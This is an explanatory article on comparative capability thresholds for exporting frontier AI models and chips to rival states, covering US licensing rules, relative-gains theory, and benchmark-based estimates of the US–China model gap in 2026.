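# Comparative capability thresholds for releasing frontier AI to rival states

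## What a comparative threshold is and what it governs

A comparative capability threshold is a rule that permits transferring technology to another state only if some party keeps a large enough lead over the recipient. Governments have applied such thresholds to arms and to civilian technology with military uses. Some recent American rules use them, at least in part, for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the chips that train and run them.

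Such a rule is one way to decide how much help to a rival state is too much, a question licensing officials face all the time when companies want to sell to one. Refusing any sale that would help the rival gives up the exporter's revenue and may achieve nothing, since the rival can sometimes buy a comparable product elsewhere. But officials who judge each sale alone can approve a long run of small ones that together close the gap. American regulations often leave the matter to judgement. For some destinations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, approves goods for civilian use. It also approves other goods if they would not make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of the buyer at the expense of US security, a standard that includes no number.

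An absolute threshold removes most of that judgement by fixing a figure that holds whatever anyone else can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a well-known one, used by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries. Rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km fall into the regime's most sensitive category, and members pledge to refuse nearly all exports of them. A drone that meets the threshold counts as sensitive even if the buyer already owns a better one. Anyone with a specification sheet can check the limit, but it doesn't adjust when the market changes. By 2021 suppliers outside the regime were selling into a growing commercial market for large drones. The United States had asked its partners in October 2019 to relax the rule for slower aircraft,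 but they had not agreed, and the bureau adopted a more flexible review on its own for drones that fly below 800 km/h.

A comparative threshold ties the limit to another party's capability. If a rule let an exporter sell any chip at least two generations older than its best one, the list of permitted chips would grow with every new generation without anyone amending the rule. However, someone must keep track of the other party's capability.

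Actual rules combine absolute and comparative thresholds. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on selling certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets an absolute threshold by covering only chips with a total processing performance, a regulatory measure of computing power, below 21,000. It also sets a comparative threshold by requiring the exporter to certify that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion framework of January 2025, used an absolute threshold to pursue a comparative aim. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the objective as keeping a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed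 at 10²⁶ training operations. A fixed number serves that aim only until the best models pass it. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

### The parts of a comparative rule

A comparative rule needs seven parts, and whoever handles the application has to supply any that the text leaves out. The 50% condition on chips for China fills them in as follows.

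| Part | What it settles | The 50% condition |
|---|---|---|
| Protected party | Whose lead the rule preserves | The United States |
| Recipient | Whose capability the rule holds back | End users in China and Macau |
| Reference point | The capability to which the limit refers | American customers' supply of the same chip |
| Measure | The quantity that officials compare | Units shipped |
| Permitted margin | How close the recipient may come | Half the American figure |
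| Updating procedure | How the comparison stays current | The exporter reports its US shipments with each application |
| Decision-maker | Who applies the rule | BIS, with other agencies that review the application |

The entries fit the rule's purpose only loosely. Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that they wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the measure counts units of a single product and leaves out the chips that China makes for itself and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter could therefore meet the condition in full while the US lead in computing capabilities kept shrinking.

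The reference point probably affects what a rule allows more than any other part of the rule, and the same chip or model can pass under one reference point and fail under another. If a government ties its limit to the rival's best product, the limit rises only when the rival improves. If it ties the limit to the exporter's own best product, the limit rises with the exporter's progress, even if the rival has made none. It can also tie the limit to what is publicly available, on the reasoning that refusing what anyone can already download denies the rival very little.

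A lead is how far one state's capability is ahead of another's. Officials can express it as a difference, a ratio or a number of months, and the permitted margin depends on which they choose. A rule may require a minimum lead after a transfer, or it may cap erosion, which is how much smaller the lead is than it would have been without the transfer. If a cap on erosion applies to each sale separately, fifty small losses may add up to a large one. A minimum lead avoids that problem, but it would let a state that is far ahead give away most of its advantage in one sale.

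In most of the AI cases, the threshold protects the exporter, but it can also protect a third state. American law on arms sales to other Middle Eastern states protects Israel's "qualitative military edge". The exporter then has to compare two foreign militaries, and the protected state has its own views about the result.

Even defining the recipient takes some care. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS can review an application for H200s from a data centre in China on its merits, but it presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre outside China. The rule considers both where the user is located and where the company is headquartered, and these two tests can give opposite results for the same company.

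### What can pass to a rival, and what can come back

A rival state can receive model weights, hosted access to a model, chips, or remote use of chips. An exporter can later withdraw some of these but cannot recover others.

Model weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training. Whoever holds them can run, alter and copy the model without the developer's help. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare the problem of controlling weights with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. They write that the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on anything people can copy at almost no cost. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so an export licence would have no specific recipient to name.

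With hosted access, the customer uses the model over a network, while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor, limit or end that use. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with a fighter aircraft, which stays much the same after delivery. Access can be withdrawn very quickly, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 when it ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. But withdrawal only prevents future use. The customer keeps the code and answers the model has already produced, and may have used those answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

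Chips are easier to control than weights in one respect, because they are physical goods that a buyer cannot copy. A government can count them and stop the next shipment, but recovering chips already delivered is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls do not by themselves enable a government to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, or to detect diversion through third countries. Obsolescence partly makes up for this. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of machine-learning hardware doubles every 1.9 years, so a chip that is impressive on delivery is fairly ordinary a few years later. Limits on chips may slow the training of the next Chinese model, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

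A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them, often in a data centre in a third country. The operator can end the rental at any time, much as a provider can end hosted access. But a customer who has trained a model on the rented chips keeps the weights, so ending the rental may not undo the transfer. American controls have treated chip rental unevenly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists third-party computing among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain that remained open to China in September 2025. In January 2026, BIS began to require anyone applying to sell H200-class chips to China to list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places, and to certify that the buyer screens its customers.

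An official applying a comparative rule to hosted access or rented chips can compare the two sides again next quarter and end the service if the gap has become too small. For a sale of chips or a release of weights, the official must make a single forecast of the gap over the product's whole useful life.

### How American export licensing works

An export licence is the government's permission for an export that would otherwise be illegal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power over exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations and keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An unlisted item may still need a licence, for example if it is going to a military user. Even if an American company releases controlled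 technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law "deems" it an export to that person's country, which matters a good deal to AI developers with international staff.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application to BIS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go to an operating committee, then an advisory committee, then a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally the president. The departments must finish their part within 90 days of registration, but the president has no deadline. The 30- and 90-day limits leave little time to work out how far ahead one country is in AI, so an official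 applying a comparative threshold needs an estimate that already exists when the application arrives.

Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. CSIS calls this an automatic "no", which is close to the practical effect, although an applicant may still try to overcome the presumption. Under *case-by-case review*, officials weigh each application with no stated leaning either way. The choice of policy affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved H200-class chips from the first policy to the second in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

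Neither a presumption of denial nor case-by-case review specifies how much erosion of a lead an official should accept. The presumption puts the burden on the applicant, and case-by-case review leaves room for considerations that have little to do with the lead. In August 2025, for instance, BIS approved sales to China of two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. A comparative threshold would narrow that discretion by stating what the official must compare and how large the remaining gap must be.

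### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

For years the United States had a rough comparative standard for some key technologies. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the prepared text of a speech on 16 September, describes it as a "sliding scale" on which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this approach, arguing that the strategic environment had changed and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

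The aim of staying a couple of generations ahead sets a margin, so exporters may sell older products to the rival once newer ones have replaced them at home. The aim of keeping the largest possible lead has no such margin and, read literally, rules out any sale that helps the rival more than the exporter, however small the effect. It leaves officials with no guidance to offer a company whose product is five generations old.

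It also leaves open which policy produces the largest lead. In *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue and which the country needs for future innovation. If Reinsch is right about the size of that cost, a refusal can shrink the lead it was supposed to protect. Their disagreement depends on how large the cost is, but neither Sullivan's speech nor Reinsch gives an estimate.

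BIS imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips for China the following month, but the principle did not last long in its pure form. Although the January 2026 rule still refers to maintaining American technological superiority, it allows sales under a ceiling and a 50% condition, which brings back a kind of margin.

Whether a margin can serve a government's purpose depends on whether a rule can limit erosion at all while the rival is also advancing by its own efforts, and whether anyone can measure erosion well enough and soon enough to apply the rule. It also depends on how officials have applied loosely worded comparative standards when the law left them to interpret the wording.

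## How a transfer changes the lead between two states

Suppose the leading state's best AI model scores 100 on a capability index, its rival's best scores 84, and both states gain 2 points a month. The lead is 16 points as a difference and about 1.19 as a ratio. In time, it is 8 months, because the leader's best model scored 84 eight months ago. The lead can also be measured as the time the rival needs to reach 100, which is also 8 months while both states improve at the same pace. These numbers are invented, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites assessments that also put some Chinese models within months of leading American releases.

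If the leader now gives the rival a model that scores 92, the lead falls on every measure, to 8 points, a ratio of about 1.09, and 4 months. Other transfers affect the measures unevenly. Suppose the leader instead sells chips that double the rival's pace to 4 points a month. On the day the chips start running, the scores are still 100 and 84, so the difference and the ratio are unchanged. But the rival now needs only 4 months to reach 100, and an official who compared only the scores would miss the reduction in lead time.

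A sale can also reduce the ratio without changing the difference. If the leader has 1,000,000 advanced chips and the rival has 400,000, and a manufacturer ships 200,000 more to each, the difference stays at 600,000 while the ratio drops from 2.5 to 2. The distinction between ratio and difference matters for rules like the American 50% condition on chip shipments to China. If the leader has twice as many chips as the rival, shipping one chip to the rival for every two at home keeps the ratio at 2 and widens the difference. If the leader starts with 1,000,000 chips and the rival with 200,000, shipping 200,000 at home and 100,000 to the rival reduces the ratio from 5 to 4.

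How a government should measure its lead depends on what it wants the lead for. Months seem the natural unit if it needs time, for example to repair flaws in its own software before the rival has a model that can exploit them. If the two sides would use their computing power directly against each other, the ratio between the two amounts is probably more useful.

### Erosion depends on what the rival would have done anyway

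Comparing the lead before and after a sale does not measure how much the sale eroded it, because both states would have kept advancing without the sale. The table shows the rival's level after it receives the model that scores 92. The figures in brackets are the leader's lead in months, measured as how long ago the leader was at the rival's level.

| Month | Leader | Rival without the transfer | Rival uses the model but its research gains nothing | Rival's research also speeds up for four months |
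|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 (8) | 92 (4) | 92 (4) |
| 2 | 104 | 88 (8) | 92 (6) | 92 (6) |
| 4 | 108 | 92 (8) | 92 (8) | 96 (6) |
| 8 | 116 | 100 (8) | 100 (8) | 104 (6) |

If the rival merely uses the model, the transfer shortens the lead by 4 months at first. This erosion fades to zero by month 4, when the rival's own research would have reached 92 anyway. The transfer can still do lasting harm, because the rival may have used the model in those four months to do something the leader cannot undo, such as breaking into networks.

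The loss lasts if the model helps the rival's researchers, for example by writing their code or producing training data. In the last column, the rival gains 3 points a month instead of 2 for four months, then returns to its old pace. It ends up 4 points higher than it would have been, which permanently shortens the lead by 2 months unless the leader also speeds up. If the faster pace never ended, the rival would catch up in month 16.

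Officials have to estimate how the lead would change without the transfer, because they can never observe it. A refusal may itself change how fast the rival advances. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Export controls limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but DeepSeek used better memory management and synthetic data and still released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American competitors.

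A more systematic test comes from an American rule of June 2007, which restricted exports of dual-use goods that could help China's military. Officials had dropped 18 of the 77 product categories on their draft list. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the whole world, relative to their earlier averages, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. These firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods had a narrower but larger response, increasing related patent applications by 361%.

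In the example, a response like that might raise the rival's pace from 2 points a month to 2.5 after a refusal. After eight months without the transfer, it would then stand at 104. If it had received the finished model and kept its old pace, it would stand at 100. The lead would be 6 months with the refusal and 8 months with the sale, so erosion would be minus 2 months and selling would have protected the lead.

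Refusals may not usually have this effect. Research spending and patents measure effort, and a firm can work much harder and still end up with worse technology than it could have bought. Officials also chose which goods to drop partly because other countries sold them, so the comparison group was not random, although Liu and colleagues checked their result with other statistical methods. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, try to estimate the net effect with a model of the world economy in which countries learn from what they import. Using patent citations to track the spread of knowledge, they estimate that a 10% fall in trade reduces that spread by roughly 3% to 5%. When they add American controls on dual-use goods to the model, Chinese firms in the affected sectors do more research, but not enough to make up for the knowledge they no longer receive, so their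 technology ends up worse than it would have been without the controls.

That estimate covers dual-use goods in general and is calibrated to 2015–2019, so frontier AI could behave differently. The rival's economic system also matters. A Hoover Institution summary of research on Cold War controls reports no substantial evidence that American policy greatly affected Soviet technology, partly because the planned economy was so bad at building on the Western technology it obtained. An official who applied that finding to China would probably underestimate how much a transfer erodes the lead. On current evidence, it is reasonable to start by assuming that refusing a sale leaves the rival somewhat further behind, but by less than one would expect from the product's specifications.

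### Why a limit on each transfer does not limit the total

A rule could bar any single transfer from closing more than 10% of the remaining gap, yet a series of transfers that all comply could still remove most of the lead. Each transfer that uses the full allowance leaves 90% of the gap, so seven would leave about 48% (0.9^7), reducing an 8-month lead to 3.8 months, and 22 would leave less than 10%. If the rule instead allowed each transfer to close 10% of the *original* gap, ten would close it completely.

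The calculation assumes that each loss lasts. If the effect of one transfer fades before the next approval, as with a finished model that soon becomes obsolete, the losses don't build up, and a limit on each transfer may be enough. Such a limit works worst for chips and anything else that speeds up the rival's research.

A minimum lead does limit the total. If the minimum is 6 months, the first two transfers in the example pass, leaving leads of 7.2 and about 6.5 months. The third would leave 5.8, so officials must refuse it, even though it would take no larger a share of the gap than either of the first two. This rule is awkward to administer because companies have a reason to apply early and use up the margin before their competitors do, and officials have to keep one running total for models, chips and rented computing.

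### When the lead belongs to an ally

An exporter can keep a comfortable lead over a rival and still eliminate an ally's. Suppose the exporter scores 100 in capability, its ally 88 and their rival 84, with all three gaining 2 points a month. If the exporter sells the rival a model that scores 92, its own lead falls from 8 months to 4, which would still satisfy a rule requiring at least 3. But the ally goes from 2 months ahead of the rival to 2 months behind.

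*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts a similar case from the Cold War, in which Toshiba, a Japanese manufacturer, and Kongsberg Gruppen, a Norwegian one, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. The Soviet navy then had quieter propellers, and NATO found Soviet submarines much harder to track. The sales broke the rules of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its partners denied advanced military technology to the Warsaw Pact. The two companies took the revenue, while much of the loss fell on other countries' navies. Comparing Japanese with Soviet capabilities would not have captured this danger, because Japan was not the only state at risk and the machinery was an ordinary industrial product until someone used it to cut propellers.

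A rule that protects allies therefore has to name them and say which of their capabilities count. It also gives each ally a reason to object to sales that do the exporter very little harm.

### How a sale could widen the lead

The case for selling to a rival is that a sale may help the seller's side more than the buyer's. It brings in revenue for research, may make the buyer dependent on the seller, and takes customers away from the rival's own industry. In the example, a sale widens the lead if the points the seller gains from extra research, plus the points the rival's industry fails to gain, exceed the rival's lasting direct gain. For the model that speeds up the rival's research for four months, that sum would have to exceed 4 points.

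Foreign Policy In Focus's *The Chip War with China Is Failing* shares Reinsch's concern that American companies need export revenue to pay for research. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports refusing sales to the Chinese military but argues that losing the whole Chinese market would harm American security as well as the economy. The lost revenue could be large. Ma and colleagues cite Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

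Evidence on whether the lost revenue has reduced innovation is mixed. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* quotes an April 2024 New York Fed study that found that export controls impose significant costs on the domestic firms that make the protected technology. But a CSIS study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no negative effect on innovation. Both findings could hold if the companies absorbed the cost without cutting research. In the model by Ma and colleagues, however, research does fall in the affected American sectors, and real income falls by 0.06% in the United States and 0.39% in China.

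Revenue from a sale can outweigh the direct help to the rival only if the company could not have earned that money elsewhere. This is doubtful when chips are scarce. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI processors and memory chips, and in a shortage the company can sell a chip to another buyer instead, perhaps at home. The company must also spend the extra money on research instead of paying it out, and the research must help its own side more than the rival. If the rival can buy the resulting chips too, it gets much of the benefit. The rival can start training models on a chip soon after delivery, while the research funded by the sale may take years to produce a better one.

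A transfer can also make the buyer dependent on the seller. A buyer that builds its software and staff training around a foreign product will find it costly to switch, and the seller can threaten to force a switch by withdrawing supply. Chicago Policy Review argues that broad sales below the frontier deepen dependence on American platforms while also supporting the commercial scale that funds the next models. The sale does not widen the lead immediately, but dependence gives the seller an option to widen it later. That option has value only if the seller can cut off supply, the buyer has no quick substitute, and the damage to the buyer would exceed what it gained in the meantime. Hosted models fit these conditions better than chips, which keep working after the seller stops shipping them.

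A rival can also foresee the risk of becoming dependent. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China has long tried to reduce its dependence on American technology. Even a friendly state has reason to worry. Woodward and Rogoyski regard reliance on foreign-controlled models as a serious security exposure if such models become important for defending national infrastructure. A supplier that uses the leverage it gains from a buyer's dependence also tends to lose it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic lasted only 18 days, but Chicago Policy Review argues that every such exercise of control strengthens the case for alternatives. The theoretical case for creating dependence is therefore strongest when the buyer is complacent or has no alternatives, which is unlikely to be true of a rival great power. Whether past chip sales to China created dependence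 anyway is an empirical question.

The argument about the rival's own industry seems stronger. If Chinese AI companies buy American chips, Chinese chipmakers lose customers, and with them income and practical experience. The jump in suppliers' patents after the 2007 rule is evidence of the same mechanism in reverse. But the argument holds only if the rival's government does not guarantee demand for domestic products regardless of what foreigners offer. Foreign Policy In Focus points out that Beijing can cover losses that would hurt companies in a private market. If it does so by ordering companies to buy Chinese chips, American sales add to domestic production and displace little of it.

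### When a rival's gain should count against a sale

How much these effects matter depends on what the seller's government wants. Ma and colleagues calculate the best American trade policy towards China under two different aims. If the United States cares only about its own income, it should subsidise exports to China in sectors such as information technology, which raises American real income by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. If it also wants to lower China's income, the best policy is to block those exports with prohibitive tariffs, which raises American income by 1.43% and lowers China's by 1.05%. Pursuing the second aim costs the United States about two and a half percentage points of income, and the model cannot be used to judge whether the improvement in its position relative to China is worth that.

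Scholars of international relations argued about this choice in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Liberal theorists assumed that states mostly pursue absolute gains, meaning their own benefit regardless of what others receive. Realists replied that with no world government to protect them, states must also watch relative gains, meaning how their benefit compares with that of others. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco argued that a state will turn down even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more, because the partner may later use the advantage against it. He wrote the state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is the partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap.

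If a chip sale is worth 5 to the seller's country and 8 to the buyer's, the formula gives 5 − 3*k*, so the seller should go ahead if *k* is below about 1.7 and refuse if it is higher. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead amounts to a very large *k*, at which the seller's own gain hardly counts.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula is milder than Grieco's verbal argument. With payoffs of 25 and 60 and a *k* of 0.7, utility is 0.5, just above zero, so the state cooperates even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance that benefits its partner far more. The same point applies to erosion. If the rival will get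 an equivalent chip from someone else tomorrow, its gain from today's sale is close to zero, however capable the chip is.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but showed that the effect shrinks quickly as competitors are added. In the chip sale, the seller falls 3 behind the buyer but gains 5 on any other rival that takes no part. If there is one such rival, as threatening as the buyer, the seller comes out 2 ahead overall, and with two it comes out 7 ahead. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Even if Snidal is right, his result gives little reassurance to a seller of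 frontier AI. Chatham House describes AI infrastructure as largely in the hands of American and Chinese companies, which is close to the two-state case, where relative gains matter most.

The effect of a transfer also depends on whether the recipient is an ally. In *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989), Joanne Gowa emphasised the "security externalities" of trade. Trade makes both partners more efficient, and either can put the resources it saves into its armed forces, which helps the other partner if the two are allies and threatens it if they are adversaries. She argued that a world of two blocs favours open markets, partly because allies in such a world can less credibly threaten to leave. However, Long (2003) notes in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that earlier studies of whether alliances increase trade gave inconsistent results.

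Robert Powell attributes much of the disagreement to the prospect of war. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) derives states' concern for relative gains from the constraints they face, rather than assuming that some states have this concern and others do not. If force is a usable option, a state that gains more today can exploit its advantage later, so the other must guard against that. If fighting would harm both sides too much to be worthwhile, each can let the other gain more. On this view, a government should set *k* according to how readily the rival could turn a particular technology into a military advantage, which may differ greatly between a model that finds software flaws and one that translates documents.

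Grieco replied that Powell had left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains, and American politics gives that reply some support. Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined the American response to the industrial policy of Japan, an ally that the United States was very unlikely to fight. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* documents that, more recently, senators from both parties have stressed the importance of winning against China in trade. Some of that concern is about manufacturing jobs, which matter to voters whether or not anyone expects a war.

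*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) applies Powell's kind of reasoning directly to technology transfers. In its model, a leader and a laggard each divide their resources between arms and consumer goods. With some probability there is peace, and each keeps what it has produced. Otherwise they fight over their combined output, and each takes a share equal to its share of the arms. A transfer to the laggard increases the output to be divided, which helps the leader, but it also leads both sides to arm more. If peace were certain, neither country would buy arms or object to a transfer. The less likely peace is, the more likely the leader is to block one. Data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018 fit the model, with leaders passing relatively less technology to laggards where there was conflict.

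Their other main result is that the leader is more likely to block a transfer when the gap is large, which is when a minimum-lead rule is most permissive. In their equations, if the leader has resources of 100 and conflict is certain, raising a very weak rival from 5 to 20 cuts the leader's payoff from about 64 to 42, because a rival that poor puts everything it gains into arms. Raising a close rival from 84 to 92 increases the leader's payoff from 46 to 48, because much of the improvement goes into goods that the two sides then share. This result assumes that fighting divides the output in proportion to arms. If a lead of a few months in AI could decide a conflict outright, a transfer that let a close rival catch up would be the most dangerous kind, and a minimum lead would be the right sort of limit.

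## Measuring the gap between AI models

The scores of 100 and 84 in the examples so far were invented, and a working rule would need real ones. During 2026, analysts put the best Chinese or open-weight models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Some of the variation in these estimates reflects real differences between models and between skills, but much of it comes from how analysts choose, run and combine their tests.

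### From test scores to months

To estimate the gap in months, analysts first choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. They run both sides' models on these benchmarks and combine each model's results into one score. Then they find the leader's older model that matched the follower's score and count the months between the two models' release dates.

In spring 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated until then. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier, and so put the gap at about eight months.

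The last step requires more judgement than it seems to. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) presents data from Epoch AI's own capability index. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on that index when it came out on 20 April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The gap is five months counting back to Gemini 3 Pro, more than eight counting back to GPT-5, and about seven using a straight line between the two. CAISI deals with this by fitting a trend line through each country's record-setting models, which reduces the effect of release timing but is slow to reflect a sudden jump.

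Measuring a lead in months has one advantage over measuring it in points. If an index stretched the upper end of its scale, the gap in points between two models would grow, but the date on which the leader first passed the follower's score would not change. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that the intervals on such scales come from modelling assumptions, much as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same step as going from 85 to 100. A law that required a 10-point lead would therefore set its threshold in a fairly arbitrary unit.

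### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Simple averages break down when models have taken different tests, because 60% on a hard test may mean more than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory, which statisticians developed for educational exams, handles this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as:

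expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A benchmark's slope matters when two models are close in capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and a model with 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI therefore separates them better, but over a narrower range. Its expected scores rise from 20% to 80% within about 13 points of capability, compared with about 35 points on WeirdML.

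Epoch AI observes only the scores. It finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all of them together, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It publishes a 90% interval for every other model, and it leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

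Because of the joint fit, new data can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A regulator might therefore find that an application that met a threshold in March fails it in April because someone added a benchmark. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

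### How CAISI compares Chinese and American models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI's statistical method is similar to Epoch AI's but simpler. It estimates a difficulty for each task and gives all tasks the same slope, so a model's chance of success depends only on its capability minus the task's difficulty. In evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It committed to the list of benchmarks in advance. The models had probably not seen the answers to two of them in training: an unpublished set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers and gave every model the same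 budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process.

The results are on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

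If GPT-5 stood at about 800 in August 2025, the American frontier then gained roughly 54 points a month, so an interval of 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the interval covers only statistical error on the chosen tests, and choosing other tests can change the estimated gap by months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, its model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old.

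CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, illustrates the same problem within a single office. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI did not state a gap in months, but the dates imply about six. That is two months shorter than the gap in the spring, but some of the apparent gain probably came from the change of tests. The July tests left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro in cyber, but on the seven other benchmarks that CAISI gave both Chinese models, their scores were within about two points of each other.

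CAISI's two later reports cover only cyber capabilities, so they do not settle the matter. The first, written with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July, covered Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the second, on 17 September, covered Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

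### Why the 2026 estimates differ

Other analysts compared different groups of models or different skills. Edwards and Emberson compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights, and found an average gap of four months from January to May. Lee and Barry used a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to place Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

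| Month (2026) | Source | Model behind | Compared with | Tests | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models | 16 benchmarks in five domains | About 8 |
| May | Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models | Closed models | General ECI | 4 on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | American models | 15 benchmarks, no abstract reasoning | About 6, from release dates |
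| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Closed models | Cyber only | 4 on short tasks, up to 7 on networks |
| October | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |
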